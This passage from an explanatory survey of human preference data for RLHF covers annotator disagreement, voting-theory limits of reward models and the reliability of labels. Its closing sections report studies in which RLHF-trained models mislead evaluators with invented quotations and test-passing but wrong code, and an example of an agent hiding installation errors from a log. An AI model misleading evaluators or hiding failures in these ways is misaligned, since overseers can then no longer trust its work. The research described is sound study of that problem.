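The results from real training are weaker. On new pairs, both methods were barely better than chance at identifying the preferred response. CDPO did better than DPO only when higher-priced improvements counted for more, which is what its loss is designed to achieve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sorted the pairs by whether the winner was better in substance or in style. CDPO was ahead on substance (47.2% to 44.8%) and DPO on style (66.7% to 55.6%). Whitfill and Slocum predicted this pattern, although both figures for substance are below 50%.

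These figures also depend heavily on $\beta$, the strength of the drift penalty. The table uses $\beta = 0.1$. At 0.01, CDPO identified the preferred response 65% of the time and DPO 50%, while at 0.25 both fell to 34%. CDPO never did worse than DPO on this measure, but $\beta$ often mattered more than the method. On Arena-Hard, CDPO won about 55% more often than DPO, but it still lost to GPT-4 in most comparisons.

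The stated payments are also uncertain, because nobody actually paid. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics that found no major difference between stated and real payments, but those studies dealt with other goods, and people may have little idea what a better chatbot answer is worth to them. When different annotators judged the same small set of pairs, they agreed only about 67% of the time.

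### Strong minorities and weak majorities

Payments are also hard to compare between people, since someone may offer more money because they care more or because they are richer. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's payments by their standard deviation, which puts everyone on a similar scale. This removes differences in how people use money, but it also removes any real difference in how much they care, which matters when a model has to serve people who disagree.

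Suppose 60% of users mildly prefer response A, which is worth 1 to them, while B is worth 0. The other 40% strongly prefer B, which is worth 10 to them, while A is worth 0. A majority vote chooses A. The average value favours B:

$$\text{A: } 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 10 = 4$$

No annotator has made a mistake here, and a complete set of error-free rankings would show a 60% majority for A. The majority would be the same if B were worth only 1 to its supporters, but A would then be better on average.

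The case for B also assumes that one person's 10 is ten times another person's 1, and that the average is the right standard. Choosing B leaves most users with the response they like less. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, treat a high average as necessary but not sufficient for serving a diverse population, and leave fairness as an open question.

Errors can change the outcome of the vote. If each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, A's supporters choose A only 73% of the time because they hardly care, while B's supporters almost never choose A. The share of votes for A is then $0.6 \times 0.73$, or about 44%, and a reward model would correctly favour B. This rescue fails if A has a few more supporters:

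| Mild supporters of A | Average value of A | Average value of B | Votes for A without errors | Votes for A with Bradley–Terry errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 4 | 60% | 44% |
| 70% | 0.7 | 3 | 70% | 51% |

With 70% support, A wins both kinds of vote, although B is still worth over four times as much on average. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses a similar 70–30 split to show that the loss can be arbitrarily large. If B were worth 1,000 to its supporters instead of 10, the vote would hardly change, because they already choose B almost every time.

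More generally, Aouad and colleagues show that when the differences between responses follow a normal distribution, RLHF learns a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is the variance of their choices, so people who waver between responses count for more than people who choose consistently. Because strong preferences usually produce consistent choices, RLHF gives them less weight.

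The response with more votes does have the higher average value when people's preferences vary symmetrically around the average, as Aouad and colleagues prove. Their sign estimator trains the reward model to match as many choices as possible, regardless of the size of the reward gaps it predicts. In simulations with artificial personas based on real users, it disagreed with the population's average preference on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for standard RLHF. The sign estimator would not help in the 70–30 example, where preferences are lopsided and the majority favours A.

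### The worst case for RLHF and DPO

Gölz and colleagues use "distortion", a term from voting theory, to measure how bad the average outcome can get. A training method's distortion is the highest average value that any permitted policy could reach, divided by the average value that the method's policy reaches, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means the method might achieve only half of the highest possible average value.

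They assume that each response is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and that users make Bradley–Terry errors based on their own values:

$$P(\text{user prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \sigma\big(s\,[u(y_1) - u(y_2)]\big)$$

Here $u(y)$ is the value of response $y$ to the user, and $s$ sets how consistently users choose the response they value more. The analysis covers a single prompt with unlimited comparisons, so the loss cannot come from too little data or poor generalisation.

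If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(s) = \frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-s}}{1 - e^{-s}}$$

when there are many responses. Gölz and colleagues suggest a realistic value for $s$ of about 4.6, at which users choose a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time. $D(s)$ is then about 2.34.

The proof uses a small minority with strong preferences. Suppose 2.3% of users value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.01. The minority chooses the special response 99% of the time, while the majority leans very slightly against it. These effects cancel, so every pair of responses splits the vote evenly. A training method could therefore find the special response only by luck, even though its average value is 0.023, which is 2.34 times the average of each other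 response (about 0.0098).

RLHF has higher distortion than this minimum. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF because the two methods lead to the same policy under these assumptions. Gölz and colleagues compare them with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which doesn't score responses. The goal of NLHF is a policy whose responses win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any other permitted policy. The table gives the worst-case distortion for $s = 4.6$.

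| Setting | RLHF and DPO | NLHF |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on drift from the reference policy | above 2.34, at most 5.5 | 2.34 |
| Limited drift | no fixed bound known; grows at least exponentially with $s$ | 2.34 |
| Limited drift, and the two responses in a pair not sampled independently | unbounded | 2.34 |

Limiting how far the policy can drift from the reference policy hurts RLHF because the reward model may be accurate about responses the policy can't use. In the proof, most comparisons involve a popular response $c$ that the reference policy almost never gives. The policy can't move far enough to use $c$, so it has to choose between $a$, which most users like a little, and $b$, which a tiny minority loves. The reward model ranks $b$ above $a$ because $b$ does slightly better against $c$, and RLHF then puts nearly all the probability on $b$.

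This construction works only if the compared responses are very different from those the reference policy would give. Developers often sample both responses from the model they are about to train, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case. Their bounds also describe the worst possible population, which may be nothing like a real one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* lists a 2026 reply whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

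### Majorities that go in a circle

The two-group example at least had a clear majority. With three responses, there may be no majority favourite even if every annotator is perfectly consistent. Suppose three annotators rank responses X, Y and Z:

| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer X to Y, annotators 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer Z to X. Each response beats one rival by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

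No set of scores can match these majorities, because X would have to score higher than Y, Y higher than Z, and Z higher than X. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if there are no ties and no cycles like this one, some reward model can put every pair in the order the majority prefers.

A reward model trained equally on all three pairs would give X, Y and Z the same score. It would predict an even split on every pair, although each real vote was two to one. The ideal policy would then be the reference policy, so the annotators' votes would not change how often the model gives each response. NLHF without a drift penalty would give each response a third of the time, since a policy that favored one response would lose on average to the response that beats it.

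There can still be a favourite when some responses form a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues describe four responses, three of which form a cycle, while the fourth beats each of them with 51–53% of the vote. In that case, the cycle affects only how the other three are ranked.

It is unclear how common cycles are in practice. If three annotators ranked three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 5.6%, would produce a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that the probability of a cycle approaches 100% as the number of responses grows, even if some responses are moderately more popular than others. But annotators usually compare only a few responses and often agree about which are bad. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of knowledge, but the "voters" were measures such as accuracy, running time and length, which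 often conflict.

Developers could also avoid combining everyone's preferences into one set of scores. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes training several reward models so that the share of models favouring each response matches the share of annotators who favour it. Three reward models, one for each annotator's ranking, would reproduce the cycle exactly. Developers could then train a policy on each and let users choose between them, or show several answers at once. In the two-group example, 60% of the weight would go to reward models that favour A and 40% to those that favour B. The minority would still be represented, but the weights would be the same whether B was worth 10 to its supporters or only 1.

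## Why annotators struggle to say which of two responses is better

Unlike the annotators in a Condorcet cycle, who each have a complete, stable ranking, real annotators often hesitate between two responses, and some would choose differently if asked again a few days later. A preference pair doesn't show whether the annotator was certain or guessing.

### What makes a pair hard to judge

Some pairs are hard because each response is better in a different way. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One response tells the user to see a doctor at once, because the cause could be depression, diabetes or even a brain tumour. Another also recommends a doctor but adds that the doctor will quickly make the user feel better. An annotator who cares most about accuracy might choose the frank response, while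 one who wants to reduce the user's anxiety might choose the gentle one.

Buyl and colleagues also estimated how often criteria conflict in PKU-SafeRLHF and in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices. They had GPT-4o judge each pair by 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". In 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different responses. In many others, all the principles that favoured a response favoured the same one, so the choice should have been easy. Yet the HH-RLHF annotators chose the other response in 28.9% of these cases. Conflict between the listed principles can't explain those choices, but GPT-4o may have misjudged some of the pairs, or the annotators may have cared about something that wasn't on the list.

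Other pairs are hard to judge because the responses are so similar. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied pairs that had divided annotators. In one, a user has overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and asks what it means. One response says that the thought experiment illustrates a problem Schrödinger saw in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics. The other says that it shows how absurd the consequences of quantum mechanics can seem. Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how much expertise each response assumes. But unless the form allows a tie, an annotator who finds both explanations adequate still has to pick one, and a minor difference in wording may decide the label.

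Annotators also struggle to compare responses when the request is unclear. One user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", referring to a database program. One response introduced itself as a robust and scalable server. The other printed the line at which a real server waits for a command. Both readings are reasonable, and only the user knows which one was right. Ouyang and colleagues told their annotators to try to work out what the user wanted and to skip prompts that were very unclear. They acknowledged that annotators could still guess wrong, because the annotators had not written the prompts.

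Annotators may also agree about what a response contains but disagree about what "helpful" means. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that it may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If a user has just failed an exam, these annotators could disagree about whether it is better to explain how to retake it or to offer sympathy. Developers have sometimes left the definition open on purpose. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that it largely let crowdworkers define "helpfulness" and "harmfulness" by their own intuitions, hoping that more varied data would make up for less checking.

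Finally, an annotator may have no opinion. If a user types "Hello", few people care whether the reply is "Hi there! How can I help you today?" or "Hello! What can I do for you?" Ghafouri and colleagues call an answer given without an opinion a non-attitude, a term from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political questions months apart gave almost unrelated answers. Later research suggested that people answer questions they have no opinion on to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

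### How often people agree with each other

Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. These figures sound high, but two people who toss coins to choose between two responses will agree half the time. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

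$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. If the rate expected by chance is 50%, an observed rate of 72.6% gives a kappa of about 0.45.

In newer studies, agreement between annotators depends heavily on what they judge. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators compared two lines of reasoning and could also mark them as equally good or equally bad. People can check the answers in this task, and all three annotators gave the same label on 70 of 100 pairs (kappa 0.71). *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) covers dementia care, where preferences are more subjective, but kappa still reached 0.78 on an easy comparison in which most raters preferred the same system.

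Agreement is much lower when the standard is a matter of opinion. The annotators in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) agreed only 56.0% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive. Annotators comparing research ideas in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) gave identical labels 44.0% of the time, but chose opposite winners in only 10% of cases. In the remaining 46%, one annotator chose a winner and the other called a tie. Low exact agreement can therefore come mostly from disagreement over whether a difference is large enough to pick a winner.

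Zhang and colleagues examined disagreement over ordinary chatbot requests in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with several annotators per pair. They counted a pair as divided if annotators chose different winners, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it, so the divided pairs cannot all be close calls.

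Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the divided pairs to work out why people had disagreed. A pair could have several causes:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Level of expertise assumed | 10% | 10% |
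| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues identified. When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response discussed the factors to consider in 356 words, while another said in 53 that it depends on the person. The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. However, they inferred the causes by reading the pairs themselves. Three of them classified the same examples and reached a kappa of only about 0.59, which suggests that it can be hard to tell why two people disagreed even with both responses in view.

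### Asking the same person again

Disagreement between two people might mean that they want different things, or that each of them is unsure. One way to find out is to give the same person the same pair of responses twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared two answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. One answer used stored information about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

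| Original preference | Chose the same side again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These people were the users themselves, so they did not have to guess what the user wanted. They still failed to repeat about a third of their choices, although some of those choices may have changed to "about the same" rather than to the other response. Strong preferences seem to have been more stable, as one would expect, but with only ten people and 75 comparisons, chance could easily produce a 15-point gap between strong and weaker preferences.

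Two annotators with identical tastes can still disagree often if each wavers between the responses. If someone chooses response A 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, they will make the same choice twice in $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of cases. Two people with the same tendency would also agree 68% of the time. Agreement of around 70% between annotators therefore does not by itself show that they want different things.

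### Ratings against rankings

Developers chose rankings partly because people seemed to find them easier than scores. *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (Stureborg, Chen et al., 2024) provides evidence for this. In the study, crowdworkers judged replies to people worried about vaccines. Each reply was meant to build on an opinion the worried person already held, such as strong support for the military. Some workers compared two replies, and others scored single replies from 1 to 5.

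Annotators agreed on 57.3% of the relative labels but only 44.2% of the absolute scores. One reason was that 19.5% of pairs tied when annotators scored the replies, but only 8.5% tied when they compared the replies directly. The researchers had tried the scale themselves and found it hard to decide where "well tailored" ended and "very well tailored" began, a boundary that direct comparison doesn't require.

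Stureborg and colleagues then invited back the 8% of workers who had done best on the tutorial examples, and agreement on relative labels rose to 73.2%. These workers may have been more careful, but they had also been chosen for matching the researchers' own answers, so the increase may partly reflect a shared view of the task.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found no such advantage for comparison. They asked 33 computer science students to judge 720 pairs from HH-RLHF, both by rating each response and by comparing the two. Two students agreed on the better response, or on a tie, in 59% of cases when they compared and in 54% when the researchers derived the preference from ratings. Kappa was almost the same, at 0.40 and 0.38. Students picked opposite winners more often when comparing (19%) than when rating (14%). The instructions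 deliberately left "quality" vague, whereas the vaccine study set out five criteria, so comparison may help more when annotators have specific criteria.

The two methods also give different answers about the same responses. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 and separate rankings for responses from Alpaca-7B. It counted the higher-rated response as the winner under the rating method and checked whether that response also won the direct comparison. Dsouza and Kovatchev made a similar check, with the advantage that the same person had provided both judgements.

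| Result of the two methods | Bansal and colleagues | Dsouza and Kovatchev |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 41% | 60% |
| A tie by one method, a winner by the other | 45% | 28% |
| Opposite winners | 14% | 12% |

Bansal and colleagues report that ratings and rankings conflict in about 60% of comparisons. In most of these conflicts, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. Outright reversals are much rarer, but among comparisons where both methods produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

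Conflicting pairs tended to be closer in quality, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people then judge by whichever attribute seems important at that moment. In one example, the annotators who ranked the responses liked one for its density and found the other dull. But the raters gave the dense response low ratings because they disliked its density and thought it had not followed the instructions. Some of this conflict may therefore come from differences between people. Even the same students matched their own verdict only 60% of the time, but they might also have changed some answers if the method had stayed the same, as the participants in the memory study did.

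Whether judges compare responses or rate them can affect which model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's rankings and another on its ratings, then used each to select the best of 64 responses. Human judges compared the selected responses with those of an older OpenAI model. The ranking-based reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points relative to picking a response at random, and the rating-based one raised it by 5.3. When the judges rated the responses instead, the ranking-based model had no advantage, with a gain of about 4 points against about 5 for the other.

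Dsouza and Kovatchev found that most pairs that strongly divided the students in one format did not do so in the other, and that the correlation between disagreement in the two formats was only 0.2. They conclude that difficulty depends more on the task than on the pair. But with just two annotators per pair, chance has a large effect on which pairs appear divisive, so the correlation would be low even if some pairs really were harder than others.

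### An audit of Anthropic's data

HH-RLHF also provides the most detailed account of what can go wrong with individual labels. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared its labels with those of eight highly rated reward models. All eight contradicted the human label in 7% of pairs, and five to seven did in another 19%. But the reward models often disagreed with each other, and all eight supported the human label in only 37% of pairs, so these results don't mean that a quarter of the labels are wrong.

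To find out what lay behind the disputed labels, three annotators judged 160 of the pairs again and explained their choices. They could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad, options that the original annotators did not have. Yeh and colleagues then looked closely at three groups of unreliable data and found six sources of trouble:

| Source | Example | Original label seemed wrong | Both responses bad | Annotators disagreed |
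|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken label | The user wants date ideas other than board games, and the winner suggests board games | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective request | One travel tip is to go shopping and the other is to visit a zoo | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | One response answers directly and the other asks for more details | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | Neither response gives good tips for cooling down, but some annotators accept the wording of one | 6% | 0% | 37% |
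| Harmful advice in both | Both responses explain how to cheat in an exam | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both | Both responses wander off into talk about television | 9% | 36% | 4% |

The table shows that disagreement and error have different causes. When the three annotators disagreed, a mistaken label was almost never the reason. In 94% of those cases, the cause was a subjective request, a difference in criteria or a difference in how strictly people applied them. Mistaken labels were concentrated in the pairs where the annotators and all eight reward models disagreed with the original choice. Each column adds up to 100% and covers only the problem cases in that group, so the table doesn't show how common each source is in HH-RLHF as a whole.

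High agreement did not always mean the choice was easy, either. The three annotators agreed more on the harmlessness pairs than on the helpfulness pairs, and Yeh and colleagues suggest this was because the annotators often agreed that both responses were bad. The original annotators had to choose one response as better in those same pairs.

### Labels without a stable preference

Yeh and colleagues' categories take for granted that annotators have preferences, even if these differ. Ghafouri and colleagues question this. They looked for people in PRISM who had scored very similar exchanges more than once on its 100-point scale. Of 683 such pairs of scores, 136 (about 20%) differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of these, the prompt, the response and the model were identical, and the two scores were 35 points apart on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these 44 cases into four kinds of annotation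 response:

| Kind | What lies behind the answer | Example and scores | Share of the 44 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 57% |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot, which depends on what comes to mind | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 32% |
| Measurement artefact | A misreading or a fault in the task | A response that only repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 | 9% |
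| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one | Agreement that someone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person: 63 and 85 | 2% |

The 44 cases are all ones in which people contradicted themselves, which is where genuine preferences should be rarest, so the finding that 57% had no preference behind them doesn't extend to all labels in PRISM. Ghafouri and colleagues also classified the cases by their content, without asking the annotators. For example, they treated inconsistent scores for a greeting as non-attitudes because a greeting gives people so little to have a preference about.

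PluriHarms, their other dataset, contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful a prompt is. To test whether wording mattered, they compared each annotator's ratings within three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different technical language. In four other pairs, one prompt was clearly more harmful, but annotators rated the less harmful one more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases.

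In PluriHarms, these inconsistencies did not average out over many annotators, as random ones might. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts.

This shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the new verdicts are more accurate. Because the scale stops at 100, an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look very consistent, even if they give the ratings little thought. This could explain part of the link between consistency and high ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models.

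They report that inconsistencies remained among annotators who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear items, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that annotators weren't paying attention. Background, political views and personality barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers couldn't solve the problem by hiring a different type of person.

The evidence from PRISM and PluriHarms concerns scores, so it applies less directly to ranking labels. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one of two responses is clearly better, and that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth learning from. But a Bradley–Terry model would treat the choices of a person with no preference the same as those of a person torn between two good reasons, if both chose A equally often.

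### When the judges are experts

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested whether hiring specialists avoids these problems. Three certified psychiatrists held a 90-minute session to align their standards, then each scored 360 model responses to invented messages about mental health. They used eight five-point scales for qualities such as empathy, correctness and potential harm.

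The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight scales, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about those on attention-deficit disorder, but the level of disagreement varied only modestly between topics.

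Interviews suggested that each psychiatrist followed a coherent approach. One cared most about whether a response could hurt someone. Another cared about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and gave little credit to safe replies that were cold enough to make the person close the chat. The third wanted responses to take account of the user's culture and circumstances.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether responses made the limits of AI clear. The third gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2 because they did not explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. The first accepted responses that suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. More careful reading would not settle this, since both could see what each response contained. A more detailed scale could record whether each element was present, but someone would still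 have to decide which elements a good response needs.

The low reliability figures may exaggerate how much the psychiatrists would disagree about rankings. The version of the intraclass correlation that Jafari and colleagues used counts a difference in strictness as disagreement, but if one psychiatrist scored every response a point lower than another, the two would still rank the responses in the same order. Rankings would still be hard to get from the scale for limits, though, because a psychiatrist who gives almost every response a 2 would call most pairs a tie.

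Experts sometimes agree more than this. Two experts who rated emotional support from language models in *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.80 on the factor "Soothe" and 0.69 on "Reframe", but only 0.40 on "Endorse". Expertise seems to help most when the experts share a definition of what they are rating.

### Telling error, disagreement and absence apart

Researchers have usually divided disagreement into two kinds. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls it noise when it comes from lapses of attention or unclear guidelines, and signal when people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) similarly separates random from systematic variation, whether it comes from the data, the task or the annotators. A non-attitude, where the annotator has no preference, is harder to classify because there is no true label for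 noise to obscure.

These cases call for different treatment. If annotators make random mistakes, a developer can collect more votes. If they want different things, more votes will measure the disagreement but won't remove it. If they have no preference, even a large majority may reflect only the layout of the screen. The table shows how each of the three cases could lead 80% of annotators to choose response A over response B when A is shown first.

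| What produces the votes | Two people agree | One person agrees with their earlier choice | Votes for A when B comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error: everyone prefers A but picks B by mistake 20% of the time | 68% | 68% | 80% |
| Real disagreement: 80% firmly prefer A and 20% firmly prefer B | 68% | 100% | 80% |
| No preference: people pick whichever response comes first 80% of the time | 68% | 68% | 20% |

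A dataset with one label per pair can't separate real disagreement from error or from a habit of picking the first response. Neither can a dataset with a thousand labels per pair if each person judges the pair only once and everyone sees the responses in the same order. Repeated judgements by the same person identify real disagreement, because people with firm preferences choose the same response each time. Changing the order of the responses then distinguishes error from a habit of picking the first one.

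Real annotators will not fit the rows exactly. They may remember their earlier choice, which makes them look more consistent than they are, or they may have changed their minds for a good reason. A person with no preference may also follow a stable habit, such as always choosing the longer response, and would pass both tests. A developer would need pairs that vary in length and other superficial features but have the same content to detect this.

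None of these checks can detect that two people define "helpful" differently. Someone who always takes it to mean "informative" will repeat their choices reliably, and so will someone who always takes it to mean "supportive". On the exam pair, they would look like two people with different values. A developer could ask for their reasons, or ask separately which response is more informative and which is more supportive. If they agree on both questions, they disagree only about what "helpful" means or which quality should count for more. Clearer instructions might settle a disagreement about the meaning.

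Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the same annotators had judged similar items more than once, which is rare in the datasets that developers use most. Those datasets also seldom include reworded versions of the same item, so for most of their labels, no one can now tell whether the annotator made a firm choice or guessed.

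## When annotators clearly prefer the worse response

Annotators can firmly prefer the worse response. Suppose one response gives the wrong year for a treaty and supports it with an invented quotation, while another gives the right year without a source. If 95 of 100 annotators choose the response with the quotation, and choose it again a week later with the order reversed, the label looks like a firm preference, and someone would have to look up the treaty to find the mistake.

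The label is a mistake only if the developer wants accuracy. If the developer wants to know which response people like on first reading, all 95 annotators are right. Developers can't use agreement between annotators to detect a label that is wrong by the intended standard, because people misled by the same quotation will agree with each other.

### Convincing wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran what they call the first systematic study of whether ordinary RLHF makes such mistakes more common. They chose two tasks with answers they could check. In the first, a model read a question about a long passage, picked one of two answers and argued for it. Three to five people with no time limit had already established the correct answer. In the second, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of its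 roughly 34 tests.

People then judged the model's work from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version was which. For the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer. They could consult the passage, but reading all of it would take most people about 15 minutes. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

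Wen and colleagues trained the reading model separately with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, where users compare responses from two models. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the students, who in a pilot had written only two or three simple tests per program.

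| Measure | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often people approved the output | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the outputs were correct. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance, and adding more votes then makes the majority verdict less accurate. If nine people each had an independent 58.5% chance of being wrong on every question, their majority verdict would be wrong 70% of the time.

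Carelessness doesn't explain these errors. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after RLHF, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of the people in each setting, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible evaluators. On the reading task, people also said they were completely certain of more wrong answers, so asking about confidence would not have exposed the problem.

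For a passage about open-access journals, both versions of the model chose the wrong answer, that redirecting funds to these journals would bring publishers more money. The original model argued for it in general terms. The trained model made up quotations with figures in billions of dollars, and an evaluator agreed because of the statistics. In the programming task, one program from the trained model passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer layout made the error easy to find.

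The evaluators judged one output at a time, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how often they would have ranked a worse response above a better one. Later criticism raises a more serious doubt about what caused the change.

### A flaw in the training

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) examined the code and found that the reading model received only the beginning of each passage during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

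Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original result seems to depend on more than the missing text.

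They repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and had limited programs to a length that may have favoured dense code. Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was deliberate, because people who evaluate responses in practice also lack information.

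The human results still show that people under time pressure will accept a convincing wrong answer. They are weak evidence that RLHF normally teaches a model to write one, because this reading model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. Evidence from other tasks gives some support for that idea, but it is mixed. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, a model's paltering (misleading people with literally true statements) led to worse decisions in a marketplace task, but its vague wording became less misleading.

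### When the annotator sees only part of what happened

A person can be in the same position as those reward models. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe an annotator who reasons well but sees only part of what an AI system did. Let $s$ be the full record of events, $G(s)$ its true value and $o$ the part that the annotator sees. The annotator considers what might have happened, gives each possibility a probability $B(s \mid o)$, and works out an average value:

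$$v(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

The annotator then compares two records by these averages, with the usual Bradley–Terry errors.

In one example, an AI agent has to install software for a graphics card, including a package called CUDA. The annotator sees only a log. The agent can add `2>/dev/null` to its command, which discards any error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the agent never tried to install it or the installation failed and the agent hid the error.

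Suppose the annotator thinks there is a 10% chance that a log like this hides a failure. The values below are invented. A hidden failure is worse than a visible one because the user doesn't know anything needs fixing.

| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Value to the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Success | 6 | 6 |
| Installation failed, error shown | Error | −4 | −4 |
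| Installation failed, error hidden | Nothing about CUDA | −6 | 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6 |
| Agent never tried | Nothing about CUDA | 0 | −0.6 |

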